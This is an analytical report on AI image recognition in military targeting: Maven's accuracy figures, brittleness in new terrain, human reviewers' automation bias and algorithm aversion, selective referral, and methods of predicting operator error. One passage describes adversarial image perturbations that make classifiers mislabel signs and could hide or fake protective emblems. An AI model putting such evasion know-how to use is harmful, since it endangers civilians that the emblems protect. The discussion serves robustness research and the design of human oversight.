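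On that description, the figures measure something close to sensitivity. Out of 100 tanks, soldiers would identify 84 and Maven 60. The figures do not include how many tractors or buses Maven labelled as tanks, so they cannot be used to calculate how many of its flags were wrong. Manson also told The Wire China that the Maven team found it hard to test the algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84 per cent may be a fair result for one test, but it is not a general measure of analysts' performance.

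The comparison also leaves out the images that nobody looks at. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. An analyst who recognises 84 per cent of tanks does so only in the images they view. Maven's developers made the same argument for having algorithms search large areas and people verify the results. Low sensitivity may be acceptable for that purpose, but every false positive still takes up a reviewer's time.

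Older accuracy figures appear to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, describes special operators in Somalia who found the software useless and disconnected it, and says that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had begun to help them. Both could be true, since the program in the example of 1,000 buildings was 90 per cent accurate overall even though 68 per cent of its flags were wrong. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure that follows directly from tests. That criticism also applies to anyone who defends targeting software with a single accuracy figure.

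During one live raid, the algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A single detection does not establish how reliable the algorithm is, but it shows that software and people do not always miss the same things, which is when a second check is most useful.

### New regions, camouflage and deception

A model can lose most of its accuracy in a new environment. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, they could not recognise tanks or handle snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. They also could not distinguish working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage.

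Engineers call this brittleness. A model learns whatever patterns in its training images go with the label "tank", and these may include the sand around the tank. US forces responded by collecting new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and asking suppliers to retrain the algorithms. The scores began to recover, but it took time. The software a force relies on may therefore be least accurate in the first days of a war in a new place, when the force wants to strike the most targets.

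The 2026 accounts describe progress but give no new error rates. The military trained algorithms on images of Chinese vessels from 2023 and later showed the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the algorithms could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that accuracy is lower than anyone would want, and that a splash of seawater on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones meant to carry it, partly because it is difficult to fit the software to many different drones.

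CSIS states that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024, but the assessment it uses as a starting point measured productivity. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. This is good evidence that the platform saves labour, but it does not show how many of its flags are wrong. Maven's current models may be much better than the 60 per cent figure suggests, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without published results on recent imagery.

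Published accuracy figures for easy targets are a poor guide to performance at the front line. Lewis and Ilachinski cite Chinese work that reported 92 per cent accuracy in identifying US military aircraft on runways, but aircraft have distinctive shapes and runways are plain backgrounds. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets at the front line because the rest are camouflaged. His figure is an estimate rather than a test result. He thinks the technology works better in large offensives against forces that are not hiding.

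Besides camouflage, deliberate deception can involve small changes to an image, chosen to exploit the way a model works. Researchers have found that such changes can make the model return the wrong label. In an experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, markings that looked like wear and tear caused a model to read every stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Someone could use the same method to stop a weapon from recognising a red cross that people could still see, or to paint one that only the weapon would recognise.

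Galliott and Scholz answer that when a second team repeated the test with a system that first had to find the sign in the scene, the system recognised the stop sign every time. The original experiment had skipped that step by cropping each sign by hand. The reply shows that a trick may fail outside the laboratory, where angle, distance and light keep changing. But it rests on one kind of road sign and dates from 2018, and Galliott and Scholz call for further research. They also want the code and training images for emblem recognition made public, so that researchers everywhere can find weaknesses and poorer countries can use the software. An enemy could also search the published material for weaknesses.

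### What recognition leaves undecided

A correct label does not always settle whether an attack is lawful. An enemy tank is military by nature, so software that correctly recognises one has largely distinguished it from a civilian object, though a commander must still consider who is nearby. Correctly recognising "two-storey building, three vehicles, radio mast" establishes very little about whether the site is military, because both a headquarters and a clinic can look like that.

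Wolf divides the use of decision-support software in targeting into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies at every one. Applied to the imaginary building, they look like this:

| Stage | Question | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | May the force attack militia headquarters at all? | Lawyers wrongly treat a class of civilian sites as military |
| Choice of method | Should analysts, software or both sort the buildings? | The force picks a faster method that makes more mistakes |
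| Choice of features | What marks a building as a headquarters? | Clinics share the same features |
| Classification | Does this building have those features? | The software mistakes ambulances for military trucks |
| Identification and location | Is the building in the sights the one on the list? | The crew attacks a similar building one street away |

Image software mainly helps with classification and location. Wolf knows of few concrete suggestions that states intend to use AI in the same way for legal qualification. A mistake at any stage can undo careful work at the others. In Wolf's example, lawyers correctly judge a factory to be a military target, but pilots ordered to attack from a great height for their own safety may bomb a civilian factory that looks similar. In 1999 NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building, although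 nobody had judged an embassy to be a lawful target.

Image recognition is weakest in the choice of features. Sometimes software can detect the fact that makes something a target, such as a person moving munitions for an armed group. More often it detects a proxy, a feature that tends to go with that fact. A uniform is a good proxy for membership of an army that enforces its use, but vehicles outside a building are weak evidence that it is a headquarters.

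Software can combine many weak proxies into a stronger one. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten indicators has a 90 per cent chance of being a target, and a person who shows nine may have an 80 per cent chance. A single contrary feature could cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. These probabilities hold only where the people or buildings resemble those in the training data. If most of the known targets in that data belonged to one ethnic group, the software may treat features of that group as signs of a target. It will then flag many civilians in a town where everyone belongs to that group.

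A human reviewer can try to catch such errors by rechecking the software's evidence and judging whether the result seems plausible. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace a complex classification in the time available. A reviewer can also consider information the software did not use, such as an account from someone who has seen patients inside the building.

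## What reviewers do with a machine's recommendation

A reviewer checking how software has classified a building can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave no warning. For example, an analyst might approve a strike on a clinic that the software has labelled a headquarters, or overlook a red cross because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice. An analyst who has dismissed three false alarms in a morning may also dismiss the next alarm when it is correct. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct data from the ship's combat system.

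If software nominates targets, automation bias can lead reviewers to approve a wrong one, and civilians can be killed as a result. The same harm can come from algorithm aversion when software only objects to targets that people have chosen, because the reviewer may ignore a correct warning.

Accepting fewer wrong recommendations can mean rejecting more correct ones. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and the reviewer cannot tell which. If the reviewer accepts them all, 100 wrong ones get through. If a lecture on the software's failings leads the reviewer to reject half at random, only about 50 wrong ones get through, but the reviewer also rejects about 450 correct ones. The lecture has made the reviewer more suspicious but no better at spotting mistakes. To reduce both errors, the reviewer needs information that helps separate right recommendations from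 wrong ones, such as a newer image or knowledge of the conditions in which the software fails.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice in a military task. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed trials, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.

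In eight of the nine conditions, participants received a recommendation after each answer and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source was described as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

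Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the trials in which they could. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, it rises from 20 per cent for people with the least background to a peak of 25 per cent, then falls to 16 per cent for people with the most. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

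The fall at the upper end of that curve is less certain than the rest, because few participants had much background in AI, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily an error, since the advice was often right. There is some evidence that background helped people tell good advice from bad. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of consequential changes that were correct rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background increased.

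In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last three rows of the table cover only AI advice in the easier trials, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

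| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, when the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
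| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The switching rates of 0.065 for cadets and 0.116 for civilians are harder to interpret, because the paper's summary tables list 0.14 and 0.23 for what appears to be the same measure, without explaining the difference. In both pairs of figures, the cadets switched about 60 per cent as often as the civilians.

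Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that the two groups hardly differed in it, but the row probably includes many people who were not averse to the AI's advice. The AI was right in about half of the trials, so if people had rejected correct advice in 45 per cent of all trials, they would have rejected it about nine times in ten when it was given. More likely, the measure counts everyone who did not switch, including those whose first answer already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about aversion, though it is reasonable evidence about automation bias.

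It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped. But the civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap still remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. In that model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against AI education as the explanation.

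The samples also differ in other ways. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI familiar to many more people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of AI, but attitudes to a machine's advice might depend on it. The civilians came from nine countries and were mostly women, while 72 per cent of the cadets were men. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did received a small amount of course credit.

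Nobody's life depended on the answers, and cadets are not experienced targeting officers. Both experiments had people answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting screen may show the software's label first. Neither tested whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning. The cadets' 8 per cent rate should therefore not be used as the error rate of a real targeting staff. The experiments do show that some people will abandon a correct identification because a machine's recommendation contradicts it, even when they can check the answer themselves.

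### Why radiologists gained nothing on average

Radiologists, like imagery analysts, are trained to interpret pictures. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from the records of 324 patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI's predicted probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers used the combined opinion of five specialists as the correct answer.

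The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate.

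Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that fit this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake could easily occur in targeting. Suppose that half of all buildings of a certain kind are headquarters. An analyst sees vehicles outside one and puts the chance at 80 per cent, and the software also gives 80 per cent. If these are independent pieces of evidence, their odds of 4 to 1 each multiply to 16 to 1, or a 94 per cent chance. But if the software based its estimate on the same vehicles, the chance is still 80 per cent.

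Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compare the radiologists with members of the public who used an AI to check whether statements were true. They describe how people combine the two sources with a formula:

log-odds of final judgement = b × log-odds of AI prediction + c × log-odds of own judgement

If the AI's prediction and the reviewer's own judgement are independent, both should get a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and themselves 0.87, so an AI prediction of 90 per cent moved them only as far as one of 64 per cent should have. The fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8, which is nearly right, but gave themselves 1.6, so they treated their own judgement of 70 per cent as if it were almost 80 per cent. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs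 overrate themselves. Two experiments on different tasks cannot establish that. If it is true, telling targeting staff to trust the software less could make their judgements worse.

The radiology result fits earlier research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. When people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both. These experiments and the radiology experiment used older systems, and the radiology algorithm dates from 2019. Later results are more varied, and the most encouraging come from breast screening.

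### Why breast screening did better

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also had the software's findings.

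The AI-supported procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. False positives did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers might only mean finding harmless ones, so the trial's final results, published in January 2026, are more informative. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76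 without. AI-supported screening therefore met the trial's test for being no worse than double reading, but the 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI support, at 80.5 per cent compared with 73.8 per cent. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

MASAI's results may differ from those of the chest X-ray experiment mainly because MASAI, besides showing radiologists a prediction, used the AI to decide which mammograms would benefit most from a second reader. That can help even if radiologists are poor at combining a machine's probability with their own judgement. The tasks also differed, since the mammogram readers were looking for one disease and the chest radiologists assessed several conditions. MASAI tested the whole procedure, so it cannot show how much each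 part contributed.

Simply showing radiologists the AI's findings can also help. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study covered by the same review, radiologists working alone detected 13.8 per cent more cancers with AI support, with no significant change in recalls. The chest X-ray result therefore does not apply to all experts who use AI.

Breast screening has safeguards that targeting lacks. A false positive leads to further tests, not directly to surgery. With a specificity of 98.5 per cent, screening wrongly recalls about 15 of every 1,000 women, more than twice the number in whom it finds cancer. That ratio may be acceptable for recalls, but in targeting it would mean striking more civilian sites than military ones. Screening programmes also learn about many of their misses when patients fall ill, feedback that targeting staffs rarely get.

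MASAI also assigned the most human review to the examinations the AI rated most suspicious. A military force that rushed its review of the targets its software scored with the highest confidence would do the opposite.

### When wrong recommendations are rare

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. After a long run of empty images, people give up the search sooner and need stronger evidence before they report anything.

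Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half of them showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

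For a reviewer of machine recommendations, the rare item is the wrong recommendation. Suppose the search volunteers' miss rates applied to 1,000 proposed targets. If 100 of the targets were civilian, reviewers would approve 16 of them. If better software reduced the number of civilian targets to ten, reviewers would approve three. The tenfold reduction in software errors would still save lives, but it would cut wrongful approvals only about fivefold. Reviewers tested on a set full of mistakes will also miss a smaller share of them than they would in daily work.

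Trust in a reliable machine may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, far more often than any force would tolerate in a fielded system. Reviewers who have seen hundreds of good recommendations in a row might follow a bad one more readily than the cadets did.

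Planting false folders among the real ones, as suggested earlier, would help with both problems because reviewers would see errors more often. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because reviewers who learn to catch mistyped coordinates may still approve a strike on a clinic if its folder contains a well-written false description.

### Judgement first, test records and explanations

One way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to record it before showing them the machine's. An analyst would write "probably a clinic, 60 per cent" and only then see that the software's label is "headquarters". The record preserves the disagreement, even if the analyst then gives way, and a supervisor can later check which judgement was right. This order also prevents the software's label from influencing what the analyst notices first.

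Asking reviewers for their own judgement first does not teach them how much weight to give the machine's recommendation afterwards, and there is limited evidence that it improves accuracy. The aircraft experiments recorded everyone's first answer, so they cannot show what difference this made. In one version of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists gave their own assessment before they saw the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses.

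A stronger form of review keeps the human and machine judgements apart until someone has to resolve a disagreement. In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. The equivalent in targeting would be software that can send a target to a meeting but cannot influence the people who first assess it. Like any extra review, this arrangement fails if everyone relies on the same false record.

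Showing reviewers a machine's test record has had mixed results. The cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly responded to the description. The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not have made them more accurate, because the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. The radiologists received much more information, including the AI's performance figures and fifty example cases, and gained nothing on average. A test record is more likely to help if it covers the conditions the reviewer faces, for example by giving the software's error rate on clinics in the same city and in similar images.

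Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite studies in which explaining an AI's reasoning had little overall effect on people's accuracy. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An explanation such as "vehicles and radio mast detected" may persuade a reviewer without helping them to rule out a clinic. Stating which images and records the software used, and how old they are, would probably be more useful, because the reviewer could then see whether the software had any evidence of its own. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky note that there is little research on explanations of this kind.

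### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

If people add little when a machine is confident, a designer could let the machine decide those cases alone and save human effort for the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this with their online fact-checkers. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned to each being true. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to follow it. When it gave a probability of 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the AI.

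The researchers used these results to design the second stage, in which new participants worked under different arrangements:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, shown its probability | 74.9% |

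Dividing the work between people and the AI worked better than using the AI alone or giving people its help. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others made almost no difference. In an August 2026 update, the researchers calculated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. People would still receive about 14 per cent of the statements, but they would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the model's own 86.4 per cent.

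These results give good reason to use selective referral where errors do little harm and are about equally serious. A social media company with a million posts to check could reasonably use it, but a military force could not simply copy the design for strikes.

The main calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so the AI could decide alone whenever it put the chance that a statement was true above 69 per cent or below 33 per cent. At either threshold, it would be wrong about three times in ten. If wrongly approving a target is k times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, approval would be justified only if the probability that the target is military exceeded k/(k + 1), even if nobody were available to review it. That minimum is 50 per cent when k = 1 and 99.9 per cent when k = 999.

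A force would then have to show that its software was right 99.9 per cent of the time when it reported that level of confidence. To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than one in 1,000 of these recommendations are wrong, testers would need to check about 3,000 and find no errors. The fact-checking study could calibrate its AI because it had tens of thousands of statements with known answers. A force at war rarely has comparable data for the place it is fighting in, and without it the software may be as overconfident as the experimental US Air Force tool described earlier.

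A high confidence score also doesn't protect against a false record. Software that relies on a database entry listing a school as a barracks may give that classification a high score. Selective referral would then send a blurred picture of a real barracks to a human reviewer but pass the school as a target without human review.

People's poor performance on cases where the AI is confident matters less in targeting than in fact-checking. A fact-checker who disagreed with the AI could replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the study counted this as an error like any other. A reviewer who can only veto a strike cannot turn a clinic the AI has rejected into a target. The reviewer's mistakes on these cases cause delays and lost military targets, which matter but do not directly kill civilians. The exception is when a delay endangers people, for example because the target is about to fire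 on a town.

However, having a human review every case is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The fact-checkers spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the rating was most uncertain. A reviewer who sees a score of "99 per cent" may also spend less time on the case. Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement would remove that cue, although the reviewer may still guess that most recommendations are right.

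It would be safer for a force to use machine confidence to add human checks than to remove them. Uncertain targets could go to a second or third reviewer, and every other target would still have at least one reviewer, as every mammogram did in MASAI. Software could also automatically drop a proposed target when it classified the site as civilian with high confidence. The force would still need to check a sample of the rejected targets to find out how many real ones it was losing.

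## Predicting when an operator will err

Armed forces can use a machine's confidence to decide which targets need extra human checks. They could also try to estimate when the human reviewer is likely to be wrong. Researchers have developed four methods for doing this, based respectively on the working conditions, the reviewer's body, the reviewer's abilities and the case under review.

| Method | Input | Calculation | Output | Validation so far |
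|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reliability analysis | Ratings of time, stress, training and other conditions | A basic error rate multiplied by a factor for each condition | Error probability for a type of task | Reactor tables and expert judgement |
| Physiological monitoring | Brain signals, eye movements, heartbeat | A classifier trained on moments with and without errors | A warning about one person at one moment | Small laboratory and flight studies |
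| Personal traits | Scores on tests of self-control | The statistical link between scores and mistakes | People who may err more often | Simulated shooting |
| Case difficulty | The case, and how people judged earlier ones | A model trained on past errors or disagreements | Cases that people may misjudge or dispute | Medical images and chess |

Military organisations ran or supported some of this research, but none of the studies described here measured errors in real targeting decisions.

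### Working conditions

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will make a mistake under given conditions. SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a simple version that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses for reactors. It takes many of its figures from THERP, the older method with the five levels of dependence between reviewers. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, divide the work into five steps:

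1. Classify the task. "Diagnosis" covers all thinking, from interpreting evidence to deciding to act, and starts with an error probability of 1 in 100. "Action", such as pressing a button, starts with 1 in 1,000.
2. Rate eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and work processes. Excessive workload counts as stress.
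3. Multiply the starting probability by the factor for each condition.
4. Adjust for dependence on earlier errors.
5. Check that the result is not below about 1 in 100,000. A man in his forties has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a heart attack in any given hour, so a smaller error probability would ignore other ways in which an operator can fail.

If h is the starting probability and M is all the factors multiplied together, the error probability is h × M. With several bad conditions this can exceed 1, which is impossible, so SPAR-H has a corrected formula:

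Error probability = (h × M) / (h × (M − 1) + 1)

Suppose a reviewer must decide whether the imaginary building is a militia headquarters before the gunmen leave. The reviewer has barely enough time, which carries a factor of 10. Twenty other folders are waiting, and the analyst rates the stress as high, a factor of 2. The reviewer has less than six months' experience, another factor of 10. M is therefore 200, and h × M is 2. The corrected formula gives an error probability of 2 / 2.99, or 67 per cent.

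| Conditions | M | h × M | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, normal stress, trained reviewer | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Barely enough time | 10 | 10% | 9% |
| Barely enough time and high stress | 20 | 20% | 17% |
| Barely enough time, high stress and little experience | 200 | 200% | 67% |

Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to use the correction when the simple product exceeds 1. For comparing situations, using it in every case is better, because otherwise a case with M = 80 would have an estimated error probability of 80 per cent and the much worse case with M = 200 would have one of 67 per cent.

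The calculation can help a force decide what to change. Giving the inexperienced reviewer enough time would cut the estimate from 67 to 17 per cent, while reducing only the stress would cut it to 50 per cent. But the ratings require judgement. Lack of time also causes stress, and Whaley and colleagues warn against counting the same cause twice.

SPAR-H's numbers have a weak empirical basis outside control rooms, and partly inside them. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the 1-in-100 starting rate for diagnosis to a THERP estimate for a control-room crew with 30 minutes to diagnose a fault. Where THERP had no suitable figure, the developers used expert judgement. In the 1995 version, for example, they gave poor teamwork a factor of 10 because they thought it resembled poor training or missing procedures. The paper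 also repeats the method's warning that the conditions may not act independently and that their effects may not multiply.

The NRC has since developed another method, IDHEAS-ECA, which divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork. It also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how the method combines the effects of different conditions. For targeting, the 67 per cent figure is best treated as a sign of bad conditions. It is not a measured error rate, and it would be the same for every inexperienced reviewer in that situation.

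### Signals from the brain, eyes and heart

Physiological monitoring is meant to detect differences between people in the same conditions, and between one moment and the next. McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, tested it on nine commercial pilots, first on the ground and then in a light aircraft. A safety pilot flew while each participant worked on a tablet that logged their mistakes. The participants had to follow a convoy from radio messages, classify targets on the ground and acknowledge warnings within five seconds.

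Participants wore an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which records electrical brain activity, and an electrocardiography (ECG) strap, which records the heartbeat. Four also wore eye-tracking glasses; the others did not because they needed prescription eyewear. Software cut the recordings into one-second windows and calculated features such as the strength of different brain waves. Classifiers then learned to label each window as "error" or "no error".

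In flight, the EEG classifier was right 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 89.2 per cent on the ground. Eye tracking reached 82.5 per cent in flight. ECG accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and McGuire and Moshfeghi suggest that the physical demands of flying may have masked any useful signal. When they trained the EEG classifier on eight pilots and tested it on the ninth, it was still 86.8 per cent accurate, so a new user might not need personal calibration. But accuracy ranged from 72 per cent for one pilot to 92 per cent for another.

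The classifier detected errors after people had made them. This is less of a drawback in targeting than in a cockpit because minutes or hours usually pass between an approval and the strike, so a warning one second after a wrong approval could still save lives.

The classifier may have learned to recognise heavy workload rather than error, because the study did not separate the two. McGuire and Moshfeghi made the tasks harder in some periods to produce more mistakes, but drew the error-free windows evenly from all conditions. The error windows therefore probably included more periods of heavy workload than the error-free windows, and a classifier that recognised only workload would have scored better than chance.

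Flaws in an experiment's design can make EEG seem more useful than it is. *Confidence Inference in Defensive Cyber Operator Decision Making* (Ganitano, 2019), a thesis from the US Air Force's graduate school, aimed to identify decisions that analysts made with low confidence, so that someone else could review them. Eight participants first judged which way a field of dots was moving, then investigated 30 computer-security alerts using several software tools. EEG could help to identify low confidence in the dot task. It also seemed to work for the alerts, but it added little once Ganitano controlled for unintended effects of the experiment's design. Investigating an alert is much more like reviewing a target folder than watching dots is. However, the sample was small and the recording equipment sometimes malfunctioned.

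Predicting errors would be more useful than detecting them. McGuire, Greene and Moshfeghi (2026), in *Towards pre-emptive physiological error classification within airborne environments*, report that EEG could predict errors up to ten seconds ahead, again with nine commercial pilots. The best F1 scores were 88.7 per cent on the ground and 82.0 per cent in flight. An F1 score combines the share of errors that a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are right. The score depends on how common errors are in the test, so a force could not expect the same result in work where errors are rare.

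Monitoring has done better at detecting some physical states. In *Methodologies Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Cognitive Decrements in Aviation Environments*, Rice, Linnville and Snider (2025) describe research in which EEG identified hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, with sensitivity and specificity above 97 per cent. In another study they review, a classifier was about 75 per cent accurate at identifying people who would fail to notice an audible alarm. Rice and colleagues conclude that such sensors can predict fatigue, hypoxia and disorientation in simulated settings, and that the next step is to make the equipment small enough for operational use. Fatigue also matters in a targeting cell, but analysts can make errors, such as mistaking a clinic for a headquarters, even when they are well rested.

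The US Army Research Laboratory has used EEG on a task closer to targeting. In *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems*, Ries, Gibson and colleagues (2014) showed people rapid sequences of pictures from a *Call of Duty* video game, some containing an armed figure. A classifier used the viewer's brain response to identify pictures with a likely threat. The aim was to find out whether this was faster and more accurate than searching with a movable camera view. Because the project tested how well people and software could find armed figures in a game, it is weak evidence of how often people approve strikes on civilians.

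### Steps that a reviewer forgets

Some errors can be predicted more simply, from where a person looks, because people rarely carry out a step they have not looked at. *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2011) examines cases where people forget the last step of a task after achieving its main purpose, such as taking the cash from a machine but leaving the card.

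Ratwani and Trafton's model uses two main measurements: whether the person has looked at the button for the final step, and how many fixations (pauses of the gaze) they have made since the previous step. Each extra fixation nearly doubles the odds of an error. Looking at the button reduces the odds about 300-fold, enough to offset roughly nine extra fixations. Ratwani and Trafton tested the model on two computer tasks and then built a system that warned users in real time. They report that the system predicted and prevented errors.

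A targeting cell could adapt this idea. If a reviewer moved to approve a strike without looking at the date of the satellite image, the screen could display a reminder to check it. The system would need a list of the items that matter, but it would not need to infer what the reviewer was thinking. It could not detect whether a reviewer who looked at the date had noticed that the image was ten years old.

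### People who find it hard to stop

Response inhibition is the ability to stop an action already started. For *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) measured this ability in participants, who then completed a shooting simulation that included civilians. Participants who were worse at stopping a response shot more of the simulated civilians. Motor impulsivity, which the researchers liken to an itchy trigger finger, did not predict these mistakes.

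Training participants in response inhibition also reduced simulated civilian casualties. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it suggests that poor inhibition helps cause the mistakes. But nobody in the simulation was in danger, and the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would last through months of deployment.

The finding is most relevant to a soldier at a checkpoint who has begun to raise a weapon when the driver turns out to be a frightened civilian. It is much less relevant to a lawyer who spends two hours reviewing a folder and approves it because a description in it is wrong, since the lawyer has no half-finished action to stop.

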